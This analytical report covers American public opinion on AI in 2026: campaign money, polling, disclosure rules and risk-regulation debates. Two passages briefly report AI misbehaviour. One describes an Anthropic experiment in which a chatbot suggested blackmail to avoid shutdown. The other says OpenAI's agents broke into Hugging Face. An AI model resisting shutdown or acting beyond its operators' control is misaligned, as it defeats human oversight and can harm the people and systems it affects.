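Warnings about AI could serve as marketing because a frightening product sounds powerful, and perhaps like one that only a few careful companies should build. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive quoted by Axios, attributed the warnings partly to fundraising and partly to ego. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. The warnings may not have attracted that money, since investors were also buying into a fast-growing business. But the warnings evidently didn't deter them, so the company sacrificed less by issuing them than it might seem. That makes them less credible as warnings against the company's own interest.

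Companies sometimes ask for regulation because it helps them. Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that gave American regulators authority over cigarettes, and rivals who expected it to protect the market leader nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, super PACs backed by other AI companies and investors similarly accuse AI safety campaigners of promoting rules that will favour Anthropic. Some of the AI safety movement's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic. The company replies that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

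The laws Anthropic has supported, such as California's 2025 law on frontier AI, apply mainly to the largest developers. This weakens the accusation, because a company that wanted to shut out start-ups would presumably prefer rules that covered them.

OpenAI's record doesn't fit neatly into any of the three readings. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate to license the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) links to a Reuters report that OpenAI's president was urging safeguards in October 2026 while a group he funds opposed regulation.

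A listener can learn something from a warning without knowing the company's motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance a company privately thinks its next model is dangerous. A company that thinks so warns the public half the time and otherwise reassures it, while a company with no such fear warns a quarter of the time, for the publicity. A warning should then raise the listener's estimate that the company sees danger from 50% to 67%. A reassurance should lower it only to 40%, because worried companies often reassure people too. The warning would be worthless only if companies that saw no danger gave it just as often. It is evidence of what the company believes, though, and even a sincere company may be wrong.

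The public may not reason this way. In the Engagious focus groups, conservatives were unmoved when they heard that company leaders took the risk of catastrophe seriously.

### Two networks of campaign money

In the 2026 midterm elections, AI companies and their investors paid for messages on both sides of the argument over regulation. They mostly used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Two networks dominated the spending by AI super PACs, which *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

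| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders: $125 million | Anthropic: $40 million, to the network's non-profit. Amodei: $1 million |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
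| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the networks' advertisements often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded both a Think Big advertisement telling Democratic voters in Utah that its candidate had "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, and an American Mission advertisement telling Republicans in Texas that Chris Gober was a "MAGA warrior". The Public First network did much the same in Texas, backing one Republican and one Democrat with opposite messages about Trump. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that American Mission spent about $372,000 airing an advertisement for Gober, who won his nomination.

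These advertisements were plain party cues about candidates. They taught voters nothing about AI and gave them no reason to change their minds about it. The sponsors were trying to choose who would write the rules, and to show other politicians what the industry's support or opposition might mean. So we can learn little from most of this spending about whether money can change public tolerance of AI.

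Build American AI tried to influence opinion on AI itself. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the group's launch that it planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising within months. Some of the group's advertisements asked people to leave their contact details to help America "beat China" and keep AI jobs at home. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that these advertisements had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by the beginning of March 2026. The group says it has more than 500,000 supporters, so if the advertisements recruited nearly all of them, each supporter cost about a dollar.

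Some people may not have known what they were joining. One advertisement said Congress must act now, which sounds like a call for regulation, and others asked for a national standard without explaining what it would contain. The network had supported attempts to overturn state laws without putting forward a detailed replacement. Public First also describes its work in flattering terms, as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor when Transformer was writing was one of the most valuable technology companies in the world.

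### The Bores primary and the November results

The largest contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI safety, came second. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a combined figure of $21.3 million, based on federal records.

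The result is weak evidence that the industry bought the defeat of a critic. His supporters in the AI world outspent his opponents by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters who cared about the issue had two acceptable candidates. Outside groups spent more than $40 million on the race altogether, and voters also had the usual reasons to prefer one local politician to another.

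Elsewhere, both networks had strong records in the primaries, but these mean little without knowing how many of their candidates would have won anyway. By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won and one had lost, according to a CNBC article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had spent in 11 races and lost only the one in which it backed Bores. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates the problem using Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that AI donors have imitated. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

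Most of the AI money had been spent before the autumn. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sataua and White (2026) report both findings in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race in November | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and a group that supports data centres: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
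| Florida, 25th district | Think Big: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Defending Our Values: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | American Mission: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | Lost |
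| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |

The results in the table seem to reflect a good year for Democrats more than the networks' spending. Democrats won six of these seven races, whichever network had paid for advertisements in them, and most of the Republicans Public First backed lost. Public First nevertheless called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

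Measuring the effect of the money would require assigning it at random, as Larsen and colleagues did with their vaccine advertisements. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, and their best estimate of its effect on how people vote in general elections was zero. Effects were larger in primaries, where voters can't simply follow their party. If that holds for AI money, the networks were right to spend early, and an effect is more likely in the June primaries than in November.

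The source of the money itself became an issue. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. It cites estimates that the advertisements cost about $60 million. One of them attacked Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC.

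Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, argues that so many political campaigns would not have chosen the message without testing it first. Their choice is fair evidence of what political consultants believed, but weaker evidence about frontier AI, because the most common theme was the cost of living or corruption in Washington, and only some candidates warned about AI's dangers. By October, Altman himself was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He may have been right, though candidates lose elections for many reasons.

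### Paid influencers and trained creators

Both sides have also paid people whom audiences already like. On the industry side, Build American AI used vendors to approach "left-of-center" influencers, according to a WIRED investigation summarised in Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026). Tech Oversight Project says that the group spread its arguments through influencer posts on TikTok and Instagram that didn't disclose the payment. Tech Oversight Project is an opponent, so its adjectives should be discounted somewhat, but the choice of influencers is still revealing because an audience on the left would probably distrust the same argument from Andreessen Horowitz.

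AI safety groups have their own programmes. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week course in Berkeley for experienced creators, who must devote 60% of their output during the course to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British non-profit, paid for a YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of the popular science show SciShow that drew 1.8 million. ControlAI's own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views across all its videos in 2025 and 2026.

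The difference in reach is large, though people can watch a video without believing it. Hank Green, who made the sponsored episode, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us, so the sponsor had evidently paid to reach his audience without winning his agreement.

Drew Spartz made a YouTube video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a word he justified with a detail from deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. This is only an anecdote about wording, since YouTube's recommendations can make a video take off for other reasons. But if sponsors of such work pay for reach, they are rewarding title changes like this one.

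### What happens when people learn who paid

Viewers can't tell from a name like Jobs and Democracy that the sponsor has anything to do with AI. Experiments on American political advertising suggest that this helps the sponsor. Christopher Weber, Johanna Dunaway and Tyler Johnson reported in 2012 that an attack advertisement could persuade people more when it came from an unknown group, with a pleasant name and no reputation to count against it, than when it came from a candidate.

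In 2015, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky looked for the reason. In three experiments, they showed people the same negative advertisement but varied whether its sponsor was the rival candidate, a party or an independent group. Voters usually punish a candidate for attacking an opponent. They punished the candidate less when a party ran the attack, and even less when a group did, most likely because many people didn't connect the group with the candidate.

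Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler tested whether revealing a group's donors would remove its advantage. In their experiment, also from 2015, attacks from an unknown group again worked better than attacks from a candidate. When people learned about the group's donors, its attacks became about as effective as the candidate's, which still worked to some extent.

The study closest to AI companies' situation is about corporate front groups. Michael Pfau and colleagues found in 2007 that campaigns by groups whose names concealed a company's involvement moved opinion in the company's favour. But if people then learned that the name was meant to mislead them, the campaign backfired on the company. The attack on "Data Center Darline" shows how an opponent can try to provoke such a backlash against a hidden sponsor.

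These findings fit the trust view, but they may not fully apply to messages about AI. Most of the experiments concerned attacks on candidates and measured opinions soon after viewing. They also made sure that people saw the disclosure, whereas Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans found in 2016 that fewer than one in ten readers recognised a labelled online article as advertising.

Disclosure can also make things worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to offset the exaggeration. An influencer who discloses a sponsor might likewise feel free to push the sponsor's case harder.

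Nobody has tested how disclosing the sponsor would affect a safety campaign that an AI company pays for. People might dismiss a call for regulation once they knew that Anthropic had funded it, or they might find it more convincing because Anthropic would seem to be arguing against its own interest, like the criminal in the 1966 study who argued for stronger courts.

### What the disclosure rules require

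American law requires a super PAC to put its name on its advertisements and report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, but the advertisements don't have to name the donors. A voter in Texas who looked up the super PAC Defending Our Values would find that $7.9 million had come from Public First Action, a "social welfare" non-profit that generally doesn't have to name its own donors to the public.

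Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, so part of the non-profit's funding is public. But Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending those gifts on elections, and Public First Action gave its three super PACs about $24 million. That money came from other donors or other income, and voters can't find out which. The restriction may also matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other costs leaves more of its remaining money free for elections.

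Build American AI has the same legal form. Transformer could trace $500,000 of its funding, only because Leading the Future had to report the payment. A non-profit that runs advertisements about AI policy without mentioning a candidate near an election usually does not have to report anything to the commission. This exemption covers much of the sponsored messaging the public hears about AI, including messages from safety groups such as ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute.

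Even legally required reporting can reveal little. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center, which promotes transparency in elections, filed a complaint against the super PACs American Mission and Think Big. It alleges that each directed more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations were registered on the same day, with mail centres as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* argues that neither looks like a genuine independent supplier. If so, the public can see who funded the super PACs but not whom they paid to make the advertisements or contact voters.

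The rules for influencers are weaker still. The Federal Trade Commission expects anyone paid to endorse a product to say so clearly, so an influencer whom OpenAI pays to recommend ChatGPT has to disclose the payment. The commission's rules probably don't apply if Build American AI pays the same influencer to argue for a single national AI law, because a law is not a product and the commission has little authority over non-profits. Election rules require a label when a group pays a platform to run a political advertisement, but they don't clearly require one when the group pays a creator directly.

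YouTube asks creators to declare paid promotion, and TikTok bans all paid political content. Both rules rely heavily on creators to disclose that they were paid, and a video about whether AI might kill everyone may not look political.

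## Whether opinion on AI is following the course of the earlier technologies

The campaigns are trying to shift public opinion on AI, which has hardly changed in three years. Pew Research Center has asked Americans how concerned and excited they are about AI since 2021, with one small change of wording. The table below shows its totals and its figures for two age groups.

| Year | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50 to 64 |
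|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Almost all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many people therefore encountered the technology and the warnings about it within a few months, and the survey can't separate their effects. Since then the total has stayed between 50% and 52%, although AI systems have become far more capable.

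Overall concern has stayed flat since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

### Why use has not brought acceptance

Familiarity hasn't made people much more accepting of AI so far. It ought to if AI is following the course of nuclear power, since people rated reactors as much less mysterious in 2013 than in 1978. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans using AI daily rose from 14% to 21% for personal activities and from 15% to 23% for work, according to NORC. That December, 63% of voters told Fox News they were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years.

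In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults called themselves knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to about its 2023 level. Public opinion of AI scientists did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*.

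Within a single survey, however, people who use AI more often also like it more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classed adults as light users if they had used AI a few times at most in the past month, and as heavy users if they had used it many times or almost every day. These figures are from June and July 2026, except those for medical research, which are from February and March.

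| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Its impact on medical research will be positive | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Its impact on education will be positive | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Its impact on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its impact on privacy will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users see much more good in AI than people who never use it, but they expect the same damage to jobs and privacy. Using a chatbot shows people what it can do for them but doesn't reassure them about what an employer or a thief will do with the same technology.

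The comparison also can't show that using AI makes people like it, because people who dislike it have less reason to use it. The centre interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both waves, so it could check whether those who started using AI between the waves became more positive, but its report doesn't include that analysis.

Young adults fit the familiarity argument least well. Pew found that most of them use chatbots, yet they are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. Concern about jobs probably explains part of this, since someone looking for a first office job has more reason to worry after seeing how well AI does junior work. In Gallup's survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

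### The parties change places

In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. By June 2025, the figures were 50% and 51%, according to *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The Democratic figure had been 31% in 2021.

Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans in 2026, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The Annenberg survey gives three comparisons, and YouGov gives two more, one in May (YouGov, 2026) and one in September (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

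| View, in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 points |

The gap between the parties is small on whether AI is good or bad and much larger on regulation, where they already disagreed about the role of government. Even there, most Republicans wanted more done. The last row counts only people who chose a strong answer, so it may exaggerate the overall difference between the parties.

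Some of the shift may have little to do with AI. A Republican president took office in January 2025, and people tend to trust a government run by their own side. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026, the share of people with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. If a Democrat wins the White House in 2028 and these figures reverse, the change will look much more like ordinary party loyalty than a judgement about AI.

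Republicans and Democrats have also diverged in how they rate AI companies. In the Axios Harris poll, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). The newspaper also claims that Democrats have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. That is an overstatement, since 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had improved over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

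Anthropic, which the poll included for the first time in 2026, had a gap of only 1 point. Earlier that year, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. If the identity view is right, this dispute should have made Anthropic more popular among Democrats and less popular among Republicans. It may have done so, but there is no earlier score to show whether Anthropic, like its rivals, was previously more popular among Republicans.

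### How partisan AI has become

Democrats and Republicans are still much less divided over AI than they were over COVID-19 vaccination, where their actual uptake differed by 29 points. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*. They found that 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans considered AI mostly or very risky for society, while 27.1% and 29.0%, respectively, considered it mostly or very beneficial.

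Voters do not clearly favor either party on AI. In April 2026, 51% said Democrats would handle it better and 46% said Republicans would, which Fox News (2026) treats as no clear advantage. In an NBC News poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in March, 33% of respondents called both parties inadequate on AI policy and another 24% saw little difference between them.

Politicians may have little to gain from a fight over AI. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI, automation and the economy from an invented politician, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they themselves would sign one of three Change.org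 petitions.

| Statement | Change in share wanting politicians to intervene | Change in share willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear effect |

The statements mostly influenced people who started with the opposite view, so opinions moved closer together. For example, optimists became more worried about jobs after reading the pessimistic statement, and pessimists became less worried after reading the optimistic one. In a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants about two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect on policy views.

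Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to act. The table supports this for the optimistic and balanced statements but not for the pessimistic one, which is closest to what a campaign against AI would use. Stated willingness is also a weak measure, since 43% of participants said they would sign a petition but only about 3% did.

A more serious limitation is that the politician was invented, so participants had no long-standing loyalty to him. The experiment therefore can't show whether, if Trump or a leading Democrat took a firm position on AI, voters would follow their own party as the students in Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiment did.

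What politicians do with the issue may therefore matter more than what voters think now. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, identify four things that can turn a new issue partisan:

1. Competing definitions of the problem, such as a threat to workers or a race with other countries.
2. The choice of remedy, since a task force is easier to agree on than a ban.
3. The people who get involved. Academics may reassure both parties, while technology executives or civil rights groups may put one of them off.
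4. The policy area in which politicians place the issue, such as insurance or criminal justice, because each has its own committees, lobbyists and old quarrels.

Jacobson and colleagues call the deliberate choice of a policy area "subsystem shopping". A legislator who wants to limit facial recognition could present the bill as a matter of policing, which would revive a familiar party dispute, or as one of consumer privacy, which might not.

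One study surveyed 129 state legislators' offices and examined debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. It found broad cooperation between 2019 and 2022, which narrowed as lobbying became better organised and legislators turned to stronger rules. The evidence is skewed towards agreement, though. Only about 2% of the offices contacted took part in the survey, and the study covered only laws that had passed, which excluded bills that failed because of partisan conflict.

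By 2026 AI had met most of these conditions. The White House was describing AI as a race with China, and rival campaign networks were spending tens of millions of dollars. But each network funded both Republicans and Democrats, which should slow any division of opinion along party lines. If either network stopped funding one party, that would be a better warning of polarisation than a small change in a poll.

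### Whether the Hugging Face break-in acted like a nuclear accident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the public a real example of AI systems acting outside their operators' control. On the hazard view, the break-in should have had high signal value, as the accident at Three Mile Island did. Support for building nuclear plants was 23 points lower just after that accident than two years before.

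The AI polls can't show whether anything similar happened, because no pollster appears to have published results for the same question asked shortly before and shortly after the break-in. Pew finished its survey on 28 June. The Annenberg centre finished on 19 July, so its figures are at best a baseline. In May, 71% told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, and in late September 64% told AP-NORC the same, as Ortutay and Sanders report. Differences in the polling firms' samples and questions are a much more likely explanation for that drop than the break-in having reassured people.

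The best sign of an effect is that YouGov described concern as "rising quickly" in September. But by then the midterm campaign was under way, and candidates were attacking technology companies in their advertisements. Company leaders were calling for a slowdown, and worry about jobs had been rising since before the summer. Any of these could have raised concern even without Hugging Face.

Some evidence also points against a large effect. Most people in Engagious' August focus groups had not heard of the break-in. In that respect it resembles the little-noticed Fermi reactor accident of 1966 more than Three Mile Island. A simple explanation is that the break-in involved no evacuation and no frightened town for television crews to visit. A shortage of critical stories can't be the reason this time, because stories about machines out of control were everywhere in 2026.

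Even a famous AI accident would have less room to lower support in the usual polls than Three Mile Island had, because most Americans approved of new nuclear plants before 1979, while few are enthusiastic about AI already. It might instead change how strongly people feel about AI or how much the issue affects their vote.

The Annenberg survey could be a fair test if the centre repeats it. Judging by its published margins of error, a change of about five points between two waves could be distinguished from chance, or about four if the centre compared only people who took part in both. An effect as large as the one after Three Mile Island would be obvious. But the longer the gap between waves, the harder it will be to attribute any change to the events of July.

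### Opposition to data centres

Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and strong opposition from 31% to 44%. This was the largest change that pollsters measured with identical wording that year, and it came too early for the break-in to explain most of it. Opposition rose 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, so the parties moved closer together.

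Opinion of AI itself did not worsen as opposition to local data centres rose. In the first wave, 42% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 39% in the second, a difference that chance could easily explain. Heavy users of AI opposed local data centres almost as much as non-users did (60% compared with 64%). Among people over 65, who are less pessimistic about AI than young adults, opposition to the centres rose from 41% to 57%.

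This suggests that people mainly object to the building, although the survey didn't ask for their reasons. In the spring, 38% expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs and 14% a positive one. Environmental concern may matter more to Democrats, 58% of whom expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 37% of Republicans. People with different values can therefore oppose the same data centre for different reasons, which makes it hard for either party to claim the issue as its own.

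### Comparing AI with the three precedents

The three earlier technologies differ from frontier AI in ways that affect how far their lessons apply.

| Feature | Nuclear power | GM food | Vaccines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal benefit | Electricity, which people can also get from other sources | Little for shoppers at first | Protection, which is easy to overlook | Daily help, mostly from ordinary chatbots |
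| Choice of exposure | Little for people nearby | Some, with labels | Yes, unless a school or employer requires them | Yes for chatbots, no for loss of control |
| Visible victims | Evacuees, and the dead of Chernobyl | None confirmed | People with rare side effects | Some workers, but no well-known victims of loss of control |
| Local sites | Power stations | Trial fields | None | Data centres |
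| Sponsors | Utilities and governments | Monsanto above all | Merck at first for HPV, several for COVID-19 | Several rival companies and the US government |
| Foreign rivalry | The Soviet Union, then oil exporters | Trade disputes | Distrust of foreign vaccines | China |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years | Usually years | Months or weeks |

The reaction to GM food suggested that people won't tolerate even a small risk from a product that does nothing for them. That lesson applies less to AI, which millions of people find useful. But finding AI useful seems to make people only slightly more tolerant of its larger risks. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users. If that gap grows as the tools improve, personal benefit is starting to make people more accepting of the technology as a whole. If it stays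 this small, users probably see the chatbot as separate from the more dangerous systems.

Labels on GM food seem to have calmed shoppers in Vermont, perhaps by giving them a sense of control. But a label on an app can't give anyone control over a frontier system running elsewhere, and no supermarket chain can withdraw that system from a whole country. Neither American labeling nor the European boycott is therefore much of a guide to how opinion on AI will develop. The parallel would be stronger if an experiment found that people who could switch off AI in their own products also worried less about losing control of it.

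Visible victims matter because they turn a possible harm into a story about a particular person. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% of Americans thought AI mostly or very risky for society, but only 24.1% thought it that risky for themselves. Work is the most likely exception, since 41% of employed people were somewhat or very worried about losing their job or hours to AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). The absence of victims weakens the lesson from nuclear power that one accident with few casualties can turn the public against a technology. A widely reported AI disaster with identifiable victims would test the hazard view much better than the Hugging Face break-in. If answers to the same poll question hardly changed after such a disaster, that would be strong evidence against it.

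Residents can fight a data centre as they can a nuclear plant, but local opposition is a poor measure of how much people fear frontier AI. Blocking a reactor spares residents from living next to it, while a dangerous AI system could do them the same harm from a building in another state. Developers could help show what drives the opposition by offering to cut residents' electricity bills. If opposition then collapsed, it was mostly about local costs. If it persisted, especially among people who also feared losing control of AI, that would support the parallel with nuclear power.

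Monsanto and Merck each did much to shape public opinion of a whole technology. No single company has that much influence in AI, and the public may be able to tell the companies apart. Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation in the Axios Harris poll and OpenAI 68th. This weakens the lesson that one sponsor's mistakes can damage every company's reputation, and the July break-in provides a test. If OpenAI's score falls in 2027 while Anthropic's holds steady, people are judging the companies separately. If both scores fall by similar amounts, that would suggest people now judge AI as a whole, as they did nuclear power.

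Rivalry with China is the government's main argument against slowing down, and the public doesn't seem to find it persuasive. In Fox News' December 2025 poll, about eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. Only 5% of people in the Annenberg survey expected AI to have a positive effect on American competition with China, while 43% expected a negative one. (It isn't clear whether they feared losing the contest or making it worse.)

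The rivalry with China may affect how governments respond to public opinion more than it affects opinion itself. American utilities cancelled reactors and European governments stopped approving GM crops, but neither decision obviously helped a military rival. Slowing AI might, so the lesson that determined opposition can halt a technology is less certain to apply. A binding limit on frontier AI, passed while China was close behind, would show that it does. If a Chinese company took the lead and the share of Americans who preferred speed stayed at two in ten, that would suggest the rivalry has little effect on public opinion.

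AI is changing quickly, which ought to make opinion on it less stable than opinion on earlier technologies. The experiments on nanotubes found that first impressions affect how people interpret later facts, but those facts were about the same nanotubes, whereas someone who formed a view of AI in 2023 was judging a much weaker technology. Even so, Pew's total has barely moved since then. In the Annenberg survey, people's answers about AI's impact on the country correlated at 0.64 across the two waves, so many people changed their minds within four months without changing the overall result. If Pew's figure moved sharply after a large advance in capability, with no accident or election to explain it, that would be the first good sign that the public is responding to what the technology can do.

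## How much weight public tolerance should carry in regulation

Regulators have to make rules for frontier AI before anyone knows whether the public is responding to the technology, the campaigns or the wording of the polls. Scholars of risk law have long disagreed about how far regulators should follow public opinion, mostly in debates over pollution, chemicals and nuclear power. Some think fear leads regulators to focus on the wrong dangers, so experts should set priorities with some independence from politics. Others think the public cares about things that the experts' calculations leave out.

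### The case for insulated experts

Breyer (1995) argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* that American health regulation was badly out of proportion to the dangers. As a judge, he had heard a case about a waste dump in New Hampshire, where the government wanted a company to burn the remaining contaminated soil at a cost of $9.3 million. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its dirt on 70 days a year. Burning the soil would have raised the number to 245.

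Breyer called this tunnel vision. He also complained that agencies chose hazards more or less at random and put very different values on a life. Some workplace rules on benzene, an industrial chemical, cost about $180 million for each life they were expected to save, according to a review of his book *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. The book also describes sewage rules that would save one life every five years but encourage cities to burn the waste, causing two extra cancer deaths every year, or ten for each life saved.

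Breyer argued that alarmed voters press Congress to act, Congress passes rigid laws, and the agencies' uncertain science alarms voters further. He wanted an independent agency with enough prestige and authority to break this cycle by comparing risks across programmes.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied the psychology in *Laws of Fear* (2005). People overestimate dangers when examples come easily to mind, and they pay little attention to probability when an outcome is frightening enough. They also become more extreme by talking to others who agree with them. Sunstein concluded that governments should respond "to people's values, not to their blunders". Experts would supply the facts, and values would enter through cost-benefit analysis, mainly as the amount people will pay to avoid a risk. If people would pay an amount w on average to remove a probability p of dying, the value of preventing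 one death is

V = w ÷ p

If people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value of preventing one death (V) is $10 million, and a rule that prevents five deaths a year is worth $50 million a year.

This works tolerably for benzene, but nobody knows the probability of losing control over an AI system. Suppose an accident would kill a million people. If a rule removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of it, the rule prevents 1,000 expected deaths and is worth $10 billion. If the chance was 1 in a million, the rule is worth $10 million. Researchers disagree by at least that much, so the result depends mostly on the probability the analyst assumes. Sunstein distrusts public fear, but he accepts in *Laws of Fear* that when a catastrophe is possible and nobody can estimate its probability, it can be reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome, provided the cost isn't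 ruinous. His argument therefore leaves room for precaution about frontier AI.

### Errors of fact or differences of value

Slovic had long argued that people who fear a hazard despite its low death toll are weighing real features of it, such as whether those exposed had a choice. Roeser's *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* extends this argument to emotions, which can draw attention to moral aspects of a risk that people would otherwise miss.

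Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues (2005) gave the fullest reply to Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy*. Sunstein's theory predicts conflict between the public and experts, but the most bitter disputes, such as those over guns and the climate, divide the public itself. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues attribute this to cultural cognition. If people's fears express their idea of a good society, they argue, handing decisions to experts removes that idea from the law along with the public's errors. Kahan (2005), in *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, grants that experts may know more about how many people a hazard will kill. But he argues that they have no special competence to say whether society should be more equal or more hierarchical, and that their disagreements follow similar cultural lines.

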